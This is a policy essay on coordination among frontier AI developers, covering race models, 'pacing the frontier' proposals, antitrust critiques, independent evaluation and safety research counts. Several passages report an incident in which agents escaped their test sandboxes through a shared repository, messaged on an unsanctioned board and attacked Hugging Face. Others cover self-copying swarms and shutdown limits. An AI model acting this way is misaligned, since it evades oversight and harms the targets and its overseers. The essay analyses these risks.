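Trust alone cannot solve the original example, because a developer that is certain its rival will contribute still does better by not contributing. Suppose customers punish a company that uses its rival's findings but publishes none of its own, lowering its payoff by 0.4. Free-riding then earns 0.3 and contributing earns 0.4, so a developer that trusts its rival to contribute will do the same. Askell and her co-authors recommended changing both beliefs and payoffs. They wanted companies to correct mistaken beliefs about the scope for cooperation, do joint research and accept more outside oversight,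 with stronger rewards for high safety standards.

Competition can supply some of those rewards. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this a "race to the top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few recruits do this, he reports, the other companies almost always take more interest in the practice. In the example, competition for staff raises the value of safety work to the company that does it, perhaps from 0.7 to 1.1.

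This account comes from Amodei, and the strategy also suits his company. He accepts that it works best for a company in the lead, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz likes the recruiting mechanism but considers Anthropic's standard "woefully inadequate", so he thinks the improvement in rivals' practices may not be worth the extra speed.

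Some philosophers and economists doubt that racing benefits even the racer. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the standard view, on which racing is each side's best choice whatever the other does, overestimates the benefits of winning and ignores how one side's racing makes its opponent more likely to race. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people.) If this is right, a company gives up less by holding back than the prisoner's dilemma implies. It would still need to persuade its managers and investors, who may judge the benefits of winning differently.

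### Sharing findings and testing each other's models

Under the more modest proposal, developers would share safety findings and test each other's models, but each would still decide what to build and when to release it. Supporters make several practical arguments for this.

Pooling research avoids duplicated work. The table assumed that the two developers would find different things. If they would instead find the same thing working separately, each spends 1 on a result worth 0.7. If they split the work, each spends 0.5 and ends up 0.2 ahead. The real saving is smaller because some repetition is useful. If a second laboratory gets the same result on a different model, that is good evidence that the finding is not a quirk of the first model.

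Rivals may also notice what a developer's own staff overlook. The people who train and test a model at one company often use the same tools and share assumptions about how it can fail. A competitor's researchers have comparable expertise, know how their own models misbehave and are under no pressure to meet the developer's launch date. But they have an interest in making the other company look bad, so it helps if the developer can check their findings.

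Early warning matters because different companies' agents can find similar ways to escape their test environments. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, about 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped theirs and exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unsanctioned message board, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* adds that the agents communicated through a software repository that their sandboxes shared. Another developer that learns this can check its own sandboxes the same day. METR published its investigation on 26 August, several weeks after the attack. A private warning, even an incomplete one, could have reached rivals much sooner.

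A common standard would address the race more directly. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a team that raises its safety alone may fall behind, but the order stays the same if every team raises its safety by the same amount. Likewise, an extra month of testing puts a developer at much less of a disadvantage if its rivals have to do it too. Sam Altman said in a 13 September post, quoted in The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, that shared standards for "misalignment, monitoring, and safety" would lead to better outcomes. The benefit depends on the standard being good, since a gap in it would affect every company at once.

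These activities are less contentious than an agreement to slow down, but developers still have legal worries. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) reports concern inside the companies that working with competitors could attract antitrust scrutiny, and notes that Anthropic has asked regulators which kinds of safety coordination they allow.

Sharing and testing leave each company free to move as fast as it likes. They might speed up development if a developer decides that a shared safety method makes it safe to train a more capable model sooner. People who think the speed is dangerous therefore want developers to agree on a pace as well.

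### From OpenAI's Charter to "Pacing the Frontier"

OpenAI, then a small non-profit laboratory, promised in its April 2018 Charter to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did. It was concerned that the last stage of AGI development could become a race without time for adequate precautions. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but it gave the example of a project that was more likely than not to succeed within two years.

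In the race model, such a promise would remove the runner-up, so the leader would no longer have to cut safety to stay ahead. But OpenAI kept the right to judge whether another project was safety-conscious and how close it was to success. The promise also depends on one project being clearly ahead. When the lead changes within weeks, as it did in November 2026, it's hard to say which company should stop and help which.

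Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails these tests, its developer pauses certain work and notifies the others, who pause related work. They then study the capability, put precautions in place and resume only after meeting agreed safety thresholds. Unlike the Charter, which would have concentrated effort in one project, this scheme lets several companies continue developing models and does not require anyone to choose among them.

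The idea gained wide support inside the companies in 2026, as AI systems did more of the work of building their successors. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) describes how Anthropic raised the possibility of a coordinated and verified pause in June. On 28 July, employees of several frontier companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warned that automated AI research might improve capabilities faster than people could understand or control them. It said that society might then need more time, but that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and the tools for slowing down together did not exist. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

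Nolan (2026) reported the next day, in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that more than 1,200 people had signed the statement, including senior executives. Among them were Amodei, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief AI scientist Shengjia Zhao and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google. Mowshowitz noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic had also endorsed it as companies. The signers asked for the ability to slow down but did not say it was time to do so, which probably made the statement easier to sign.

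According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the signatories' difficulty was that no laboratory could risk slowing down alone. Leo Gao of OpenAI made the same point in a comment on the statement. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because the statement would help create "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary, meaning that everyone would know this, know that the others knew it, and so on. He also wanted companies to start designing coordination mechanisms voluntarily, before the government became involved.

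Whether common knowledge would help depends on the game the companies are in. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety progress raises the maximum safe capability. When the hazard is low enough, and under a further condition on how the firms discount the future, two firms that start tied at the safety threshold race forever. At intermediate hazards, both racing and pacing are equilibria, so what each firm expects of the other can decide the outcome. In the pacing equilibrium, two tied firms pause if they are slightly above the safe capability but race if they are too far above it, which suggests making an agreement early.

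Patience and faster safety progress both favour pacing in this model. But racing remains an equilibrium even when safety progresses almost as fast as the maximum speed of development. More safety research would therefore make an agreement easier to keep, but would not remove the need for one.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that rival developers will race to deploy, however large the potential catastrophe, if it would hurt each of them just as much whether they deployed or waited. Each developer compares deploying now with waiting while its rival deploys, so a harm that is the same in both cases doesn't affect its choice. This reasoning assumes that the rival will deploy anyway. An agreement that each side can verify would change that expectation, but a public warning about the danger might not.

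Although a runner-up in a single race can use knowledge of a rival's capability to decide how much safety to cut, as noted earlier, each side in a continuing agreement can use it to verify whether the other has slowed down. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* surveys race models and reports a finding that hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain.

### Amodei's three steps and the replies

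In January 2026 Amodei still thought slowing down was essentially impossible, because authoritarian states would continue if democracies stopped (Puel, 2026, *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)*). By September he had changed his mind, and *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. First, AI's growing role in building the next generation of AI had sped up progress drastically since about the summer. Second, the agents that attacked Hugging Face had worked as a group against targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

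Amodei says he saw little sense in a pause in 2023 because models were then too weak to deceive or plan coherently, so researchers could have learned little about those dangers from them. Researchers can learn from today's models both how training works and how it fails. He thinks an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* lists his other uses for the time, including interpretability, testing and better everyday operations. This part of the argument depends on the case for more research, because a slowdown would mostly postpone the danger if companies did not use it for safety work.

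His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Embedded evaluators. Each frontier company gives outside assessors continuing access like that of its own employees. They check that it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for anyone else.
2. Democratic coordination. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Holland & Knight describe possible limits on training compute, on training runs and on the use of AI to improve AI. There could also be checkpoints, so that a model that reached a certain capability would have to pass alignment tests before further development. Amodei acknowledges that some of this needs government help or an antitrust waiver.
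3. Global coordination. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes four levels of ambition, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. They include a "speed limit" on AI's improvement of itself.

The first step supports the other two, because companies that promise to slow down need someone to check that they have. It is also the only step a company can take alone. The third is much harder because, as The New Indian Express points out, a data centre training a new model looks from the outside much like one answering customers' questions.

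The leaders of rival companies responded within two days but did not all endorse the same things. Altman, who had backed pacing and promised to match the commitment on evaluators, added the next day that companies did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to begin. Musk wrote only "Dario is right". Hassabis said the essay pointed "towards the right path forward", though details remained to be settled, and connected it with Google DeepMind's proposal for an industry standards body, according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development*. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, supported independent auditors but insisted that a handful of companies must not control the technology.

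Altman had described the obstacle before the essay appeared. According to Devor's *Anthropic CEO calls for global AI slowdown to prevent internet 'swarm' threat*, Bloomberg reported on 11 September that Altman had told employees OpenAI was open to slowing down but that he worried competitors would not want to coordinate. If Amodei had the same worry about OpenAI, the public replies gave both men some reassurance. But a company can easily agree in public, and mean it, while still expecting the others to go first.

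Amodei did not want to rely on goodwill. In the September essay he called regulation of all American frontier companies the most effective method of pacing, because it would also cover those unwilling to cooperate. His second essay, of 30 November, outlines a law. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he wants the rules to be compulsory because a single company that ignored them could endanger the public. In the race model, too, one team that cuts back on safety can force the others to do the same.

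The second essay also makes pacing more specific. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, published less than two weeks earlier, Leicht (2026) had complained that nobody knew what the word meant or how it would work. Amodei proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. During that time, developers could not use a much more capable new model to build its successors, except for safety work. He would rather block models whose capabilities have outrun their safety than cap computing power. A qualified agency would set the capability thresholds, and the essay suggests no values for them.

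## The case against relying on cooperation among developers

Many critics of cooperation among frontier developers accept that AI could be dangerous but object to letting the companies that sell it decide among themselves how to make it safe. Some would rather rely on competition and the courts. Others expect a slowdown to do more harm than good, or expect large companies to write standards that small ones cannot meet. Still others want strict safety tests but think public bodies should set them.

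### Competition and existing law

Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law and the antitrust laws against agreements that restrain competition. On 15 September 2026, three days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, he told an audience in Washington that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", according to a legal commentary on Mondaq. In business slang, a moat is whatever protects a company from its rivals.

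Ferguson was worried about combining new rules that make it expensive to enter a market with permission for the companies already there to coordinate. Under the rules alone, those companies would still have to compete with one another, which protects customers. If they could also coordinate, customers would lose that protection too. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* adds that he was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic.

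Ferguson had already called competition among model developers "pretty ferocious" in August, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). His evidence was that new models came out almost weekly and that the cost of building a competitive one seemed to be falling. He saw more danger in chips, power and construction, where a monopoly could squeeze the developers that depend on it. Amodei sees the speed that Ferguson finds healthy as the problem. Cheaper entry also has a downside in the race model described earlier, because extra teams raise the chance of disaster.

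Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, is less impressed by the competition but also opposes letting the companies police themselves. She wants authorities to use existing laws, and wrote in a September post that "there's no AI exemption from laws already on the books." The Tribune's *Existing US laws can hold AI firms, CEOs liable for dangerous products* gives her main example: a company that ships AI tools without adequate means to detect and stop rogue agents may be committing an "unfair or deceptive" practice. Her later essay, *Slippery slop*, added product liability and negligence law, and noted that several judges had let such lawsuits against AI companies proceed past the first stage. Executives can also be personally liable.

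*A Reminder From Lina Khan* (Wright, 2026) cites a 1934 Supreme Court decision that outlawed a "race to the bottom". If that precedent applies to AI, authorities could penalise a developer that cuts back on safety to get ahead, and its more careful rivals would have less need for a pact to protect themselves.

Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's Antitrust Division under Biden, argued more narrowly on a podcast on 19 September that AI firms "do not need to coordinate" to deliver safe and secure products. A company whose agent deletes a customer's files should lose that customer, and a court can make it pay for damage to people who aren't its customers. Each company would then have a reason to be careful, whatever it expected its rivals to do.

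However, Kanter also said that "legitimate collaboration in the context of safety and security" needs no exemption, because antitrust law does not forbid it. OpenAI's top lobbyist, Chris Lehane, likewise saw no need for a waiver for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to talk about safety. Amodei had asked for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", so part of the dispute is over whether cooperation that both sides accept needs legal protection.

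The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports the views of unnamed antitrust experts. Almost none wanted Congress to write a special antitrust exemption, although most thought guidance from the agencies would be useful. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought the major developers had already shown that they lacked the incentive to prevent serious harm, and wanted regulation before such harm occurs.

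Supporters of cooperation can reply that liability is limited, because a court cannot take more from a company than it has. In the race experiment described earlier, carelessness is the better strategy as long as the chance of losing everything is below about 52%. The payoffs in that experiment are artificial, but real developers' losses are limited in the same way. Personal liability for executives would add some deterrence.

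Courts are also slow. Khan conceded in a WBOI interview, *Former federal regulator says existing laws already apply to AI* (2026), that enforcement could take a long time and that the country needs "a broader regulatory regime". She therefore considers existing law a place to start, though some accounts of her September post suggest she thinks it is sufficient.

Khan's approach also depends on who enforces it. Ferguson said in August that his FTC focused on companies whose marketing promises more than their products deliver. The agency confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and others over risks to consumers, but Khan doubted that the investigation would be serious.

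Competition may be weaker than one would expect from the number of companies. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* reports that Microsoft owns about 27% of OpenAI and that Amazon's stake in Anthropic added $16.8 billion to Amazon's earnings in the first quarter of 2026. Khan wants authorities to examine such ties and Congress to consider breaking up the largest AI companies.

Competition and liability can replace cooperation only if customers and courts learn of careless work before it does irreparable damage. The attack on Hugging Face came to light within weeks, which fits Khan's argument. But Holland & Knight report that about 95% of the agents ran on an internal OpenAI research model. No customer had bought that model, so customers could not have punished OpenAI for the model's faults by switching suppliers.

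### Delay, China and smaller developers

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and Nvidia's, Jensen Huang, have both publicly questioned new AI rules. 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* relays reporting by The Information that the White House considered a public-private AI regulator and drafted an executive order. The plan stalled after both men publicly opposed it. Both have a commercial interest, since a slowdown would reduce developers' need for Nvidia's chips and Meta is trying to catch up with the leading models. Amodei's proposals also suit Anthropic, so the arguments on both sides have to be judged on their merits.

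After opposition blocked a public regulator, the White House told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government stepped in further. Blocking the regulator thus left the country more dependent on cooperation among developers.

The most common argument against slowing down is that China would overtake the United States. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, gave this reason when he urged Congress not to impose "some sort of emergency moratorium", according to Common Dreams' *AI Firms Can and Must Face Liability for 'Dangerous, Unvetted Products'*. If American developers were six months ahead and halved their speed while Chinese developers kept going, the lead would shrink by half a month every month and be gone after a year. The world would then have the same models a little later, from companies that had not agreed to any of the safety rules. Amodei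 himself found this kind of argument persuasive as recently as January.

The reply is that a slowdown can delay progress by much less than the lead. Even if Amodei's proposed 90-day waiting period stopped all progress, which it would not, it would use up half of a six-month lead. A second wait would use up the rest, and an agency could extend either one. Repeated waits would therefore require a longer lead or Chinese participation, which is why Amodei's plan includes global coordination.

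The dispute depends on how far ahead American developers are and whether Chinese ones would slow down too, and neither is easy to establish. ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, a podcast episode about Amodei's essay, describes the Chinese developers Zhipu and Moonshot as still "turning the crank". One of its guests, the AI writer Nathan Lambert, argues that nobody can measure the frontier. If he is right, nobody can measure the gap between the two countries with much confidence either, and companies would struggle to prove they had kept to an agreed pace.

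Delay does harm even without a foreign rival. The podcast's guests discuss what would be lost in an eighteen-month pause, including cures for cancer. If better AI would save a million lives a year through medical research, the pause would lead to 1.5 million deaths that could have been prevented, or about 0.02% of the world's population. Counting only people alive today, the pause would be worth it if it lowered the risk of human extinction by more than 0.02 percentage points.

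That test is easy to pass for someone who shares Amodei's fears. But someone who thinks the risk is negligible, or that companies would waste the extra time, would see no safety benefit to justify the 1.5 million deaths. People who agree on the value of new medicines can still disagree about a pause because they differ on how much safety a month of delay produces.

Smaller developers have a different complaint, that incumbents would shape the rules. It applies to common standards as well as to slowing down. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, called Amodei's plan the latest attempt by Silicon Valley incumbents to shape regulation and objected to rules written by "a small group of commercially aligned companies". The American Conservative argued that only wealthy, established firms could bear the burden of heavy regulation.

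Fixed costs are one way this could happen. A required set of tests that cost $20 million would take about 0.04% of Anthropic's expected 2026 sales of $53 billion, but 20% of the sales of a company that sold $100 million.

The design of a standard can also exclude competitors. An open-weight developer publishes its model's weights so that anyone can run and modify the model. The developer then cannot monitor how people use every copy, or recall the model if someone finds a fault. A standard that required live monitoring of all use would rule out open-weight models, however safe they were. More generally, AI Central argues that a company that helps set a safety threshold gains influence over when, and whether, a rival's model meets it.

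Cooperation can also disadvantage companies that are left out. Members of Anthropic's Project Glasswing, a consortium that scans critical infrastructure for security flaws, got exclusive use of a model called Mythos Preview. There may be good security reasons to restrict such a model, but companies outside the consortium still lack a tool that their competitors have.

Supporters of common standards can answer that the rules need apply only above a certain level of capability. According to 李, Meta and many open-weight developers would probably fall outside the first round of assessments by the industry standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning. A dangerous model is just as dangerous when a small company builds it, and a company that can afford to train a frontier model can also afford to test it. If training costs $1 billion, a $20 million test adds 2%.

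This answer deals fairly well with cost, except for developers that cheaply modify someone else's open-weight model. It deals less well with who writes the rules. A company that is exempt today may face the standard in a year, and if it had no part in drafting the standard, the threshold may reflect its rivals' products and methods. Whether that would keep out safe competitors depends partly on how expensive the tests are and whether open-weight developers can meet the same safety goals by other means.

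### Who should set and mark the tests

Some critics want tougher tests than the companies have proposed, and do not trust the companies to run them. Khan called the commitments in September's White House accord "laughably toothless", and agreed that the arrangement was like a fox guarding a henhouse. Her main precedent is Meta, which began a series of self-governance initiatives around 2018. She believes Meta intended them mostly to keep government scrutiny away. Years later, she writes, jury trials revealed that the company had concealed evidence that its products seriously harmed children and teenagers. The precedent shows that a company can set up its own oversight and still hide serious harm, but it is weaker evidence about outside evaluators who have access to a company's systems.

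Even outside evaluators may lack independence if the company they evaluate chooses and pays them. The American Conservative claims that Anthropic has hired the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. If that is right, Accenture has a strong reason not to upset Anthropic.

California has the most developed alternative, in the recommendations that Newsom released in November. An executive order he signed in September had asked a group of experts how to update the state's AI safety laws. Random Lengths News lists the advisers:

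- Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins who works on AI alignment and on the design of legal and regulatory systems;
- Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office;
- Rob Reich, a Stanford professor who advised the federal AI Safety Institute;
- Jason Goldman, who led product work at Google and Twitter early on and was the White House's first chief digital officer.

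Under the recommendations, the state would write the baseline standards, and independent testers would check each developer from training onwards instead of just before a launch. Developers would no longer set and mark most of their own tests, and they would have to report more safety incidents.

California already has some of the rules needed for external audits. Senate Bill 813, recently signed into law, sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, which assess AI systems for safety and risk. Assembly Bill 1405, also recently signed, creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. Newsom ordered state agencies to speed up work on both. The laws address a gap in the White House accord, because a promise to hire an external auditor means little if any firm can call itself one.

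The experts also planned for the possibility that testing fails. Each company would need a verified procedure for containing and shutting down its models, which matters as much as the state's power to order a shutdown. If a swarm of agents is attacking other companies, officials cannot wait while the developer works out which systems to turn off. But a shutdown order affects only the copies that the developer controls. It would do little about open weights that people have already downloaded or, as Amodei fears, a model that had copied itself to hijacked computers.

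The proposed cap on recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own successors, goes further than Khan's proposals for mandatory testing and independent supervision. It would let the state limit a kind of development before any model had failed a test.

Supporters of cooperation may agree with all of this, and Amodei wants legislation too. Their best reply is that the recommendations are not yet law, Congress has passed nothing comparable, and the companies are training new models now. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September with a warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, took this view on television. According to Common Dreams, he said companies should be permitted to regulate themselves until Congress could establish a framework. His support for a temporary arrangement carries some weight because he had little reason to flatter the industry.

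The temporary arrangement could become permanent. Khan thinks companies can use self-regulation to forestall government scrutiny, and a working industry scheme would give legislators an excuse to wait. A time limit would help because companies would know that public rules were coming even if their own scheme looked successful.

Public bodies also need people who can evaluate models. 李 reports that some members of the group planning the industry standards body doubt that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the US Commerce Department, has the resources for increasingly complex evaluations. Yet AI Central counts more than 40 evaluations of frontier models by the department's testers, many of them before public release, so government can evidently do some of this work. It is not yet known whether public or independent testers, with the access and money they are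 likely to get, would find serious faults that a company's own staff miss or keep quiet about.

### When everyone uses the same test

Common standards carry a technical risk whoever writes them, because developers who use the same methods can fail in the same ways. In the earlier example, two AI checkers together miss 1% of faults if their mistakes are independent and 10% if their mistakes are identical. Most real pairs of checks fall between these extremes. If each check misses a fraction p of faults, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, both miss a fraction p² + ρp(1 − p). With p at 10% and ρ at 0.5, that is 5.5%. A second check by a rival is therefore much less useful if the rival uses similar tools and looks for the same things.

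The argument becomes less one-sided with more developers. Suppose five developers have trained their models in similar ways and all five models have the same hidden fault. Each developer's test has a 10% chance of missing it.

| | At least one company misses the fault | All five miss it |
|---|---|---|
| **Five independent tests** | 41% | 0.001% |
| **One common test** | 10% | 10% |

If five companies do not talk to each other, a common test makes it less likely than five independent tests that any of them releases a faulty model, which is what matters if one such release could cause a disaster. But if a company that finds the fault warns the others, five independent tests are far better, because only one has to find it. The shared-failure argument therefore supports using different methods and sharing what they find.

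Supporters of a common test can reply that pooled money and expertise would make it better than anything a company could build alone. A common test that missed only 2% of faults would do better than the pair of correlated checks above, which miss 5.5%, but worse than two independent checks. A common minimum can also allow variety. California's baseline need not stop developers from adding their own tests, and several verification organisations could meet the same standard by different methods.

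How much variety among teams is worth funding depends on how often they overlook the same faults. Researchers could measure this by planting faults in a model, as they can to test a single checker. Suppose two teams each miss ten of 100 planted faults. If their misses were unrelated, they would both miss about one. If nine of their misses were the same, the second team would find only one fault that the first had missed.

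## How much safety research is done, and whether more would help

Calls for more safety research are hard to assess without knowing how much there already is. Most estimates come from counting published papers, so they leave out research that companies keep private.

### Counting papers

The widest count comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* estimates that researchers released about 45,000 articles related to AI safety between 2018 and 2023, or roughly 2% of all AI research. Safety research grew about fourfold over those years, but its share stayed at about 2% because the rest of AI research was also growing quickly. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, which covered 2017 to 2022, also put the share at 2%.

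The 2% figure depends heavily on what counts as safety. The field had no accepted definition, so ETO wrote its own and trained a machine-learning model to find articles that fit it. The definition is deliberately broad and includes work on algorithmic fairness and gender bias as well as data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts a model's training data. A reader who cares mainly about models deceiving their developers would count far fewer articles. ETO also leaves out articles published only in Chinese and all research that is not public, and its data end in 2023. Safety papers have since become much more common at the main machine-learning conferences, so 2% is probably too low for 2026.

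For *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) searched a preprint server and the websites of the leading developers (Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI) for safety work published between January 2022 and July 2024. They found 80 papers and put each into the category that fitted it best.

| Category | Papers |
|---|---|
| Improving human feedback | 31 |
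| Interpretability | 19 |
| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | 9 |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 |
| Honesty | 3 |
| Safety by design, such as formal proofs about behaviour | 2 |
| Unlearning dangerous abilities | 2 |
| Model organisms (deliberately flawed models for study) | 1 |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 |
| Controlling models that may be misaligned | 0 |

In 31 months, the three companies published nothing specifically on multi-agent safety, which concerns the risks that arise when AI systems interact. Two years later, OpenAI's agents organised themselves on a message board during the attack on Hugging Face. Delaney and colleagues had listed multi-agent safety, safety by design and model organisms as topics likely to progress slowly without outside money. They based this on whether the work would help a company's reputation, satisfy regulators or make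 its products more useful. Nobody knows whether more papers would have prevented the attack, but a topic can clearly be important even if companies neglect it.

Unpublished work can bias these counts in either direction. A safety result may go unpublished because it would also help rivals build better models, because attackers could use it to get around safeguards, or simply because nobody wants to write the paper. But companies have even stronger reasons to hide capability research. A commenter on *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* points out that frontier laboratories rarely share work that improves their best models. Suppose a company runs 100 projects, 20 of them on safety, and publishes half of its safety work but only a tenth of the rest. Safety would then make up 10 of its 18 papers, or 56%, but only 20% of its research.

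The company count is also narrower than its title suggests. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) notes that the count covers only technical work done before a model's release, which leaves out research on how models behave once people are using them. The count gives a short note by two people the same weight as a large team's year-long project.

### Money for outside researchers

Grants are easier to count than safety research inside companies. The $12 million AI Safety Fund, which the developers run jointly with philanthropic donors, has allocated more than $10 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025*. The first round gave $4 million to 12 recipients for work on biosafety tests, dangerous capabilities and deception. A second round in November 2025 gave more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients for research on biosecurity, cybersecurity, the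 evaluation of AI agents and synthetic content. Grants averaged about $400,000 across the two rounds.

Some of this money paid for tests that every developer can use. The non-profit SecureBio used a grant from the fund to write 322 questions, with original photographs and microscope images, that measure whether a model can help someone solve practical problems in virus research. Another grantee, Nemesys Insights, is producing about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats. A common fund is a sensible way to pay for such tests, and it avoids the free-rider problem because the companies commit their money before anyone sees a result.

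The sums are small, though. Anthropic would take in $12 million about every two hours at its expected 2026 sales of $53 billion. The fund has also become less independent of the industry. The Meridian Institute, an outside non-profit, managed it until the institute announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own association, then took over the fund, which is partly meant to support independent evaluations of their models.

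Governments and individual developers also pay for outside research. In July 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for alignment research, with Anthropic and Amazon Web Services among its backers. Anthropic's Fellows Program, which is for researchers from outside the company, supported both experiments on automated research described below.

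### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023), OpenAI announced a team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, that would try to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company said it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to this effort.

The team lasted less than eleven months. Both leaders resigned in May 2024, and Goldman (2024) relayed a Bloomberg report that OpenAI had dissolved the team and folded it into wider research. Four days later Fortune (2024) reported, citing half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, that it had never received the computing power it was promised. It had instead drawn on OpenAI's ordinary computing budget, which the company reassessed every quarter, and had received far less. OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, according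 to Quartz's summary of the reporting. In April 2026 Tech Brew summarised an investigation by The New Yorker that put the team's share of computing power at around 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

These accounts rely largely on unnamed people, and The New Yorker may have spoken to some of the same ones as Fortune. But the accounts agree that the team got much less than 20%. How far OpenAI fell short is less clear, because the promise was vague. One of Fortune's sources said the company never made clear whether it meant 20% each year or 5% a year for four years. The team got between a twentieth and a tenth of what OpenAI had promised if it meant 20% a year, and between a fifth and two-fifths if it meant 5%.

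The announcement left OpenAI other ways to interpret the promise. OpenAI wrote that it expected many teams to contribute to the problem, so it could have counted work done elsewhere in the company. The promise was also for a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, not of any it added later. If OpenAI's total doubled every year, that amount would be 10% of the total after one year and 5% after two.

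Outsiders can check a company's promise to devote a percentage of its resources to safety only if the company specifies which resources the percentage applies to, over what period, which work counts as safety research and who does the checking. The proposal that companies spend a third of their research budgets on safety also leaves these details out.

### Whether safety scores measure safety

One way to draw a less arbitrary line between safety and capability research is to ask whether a project improves something that would not have improved anyway as models became more capable. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to answer this with data in *Safetywashing*. They used the term for a practice that worried them, in which developers could train a larger model and advertise its higher score on a supposed safety benchmark as progress on safety.

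The researchers first collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They then combined each model's scores into one capability score, using a weighted sum. They chose the weights using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that varies most between models. The capability score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the models' benchmark results.

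Finally, they compared the models' ranking on capability with their ranking on each safety benchmark. The measure was Spearman's rank correlation, which for n models without ties is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Identical rankings give 1 and exactly reversed rankings give −1. If five models keep the same order except that two neighbours swap places, ρ is 0.9. Ren and colleagues set up every safety benchmark so that a higher score meant a safer model, and treated correlations below 0.4 as low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another.

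| Safety benchmark | What it rewards | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Answers that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to bypass refusals | −0.31 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Not falling back on stereotypes | −0.37 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
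| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

About half of the safety benchmarks that Ren and colleagues examined were closely correlated with capability. Sycophancy and dangerous knowledge got worse as models became more capable. They concluded that safety researchers should concentrate on problems that will persist in larger models, and that anyone who proposes a safety benchmark should report its correlation with capability.

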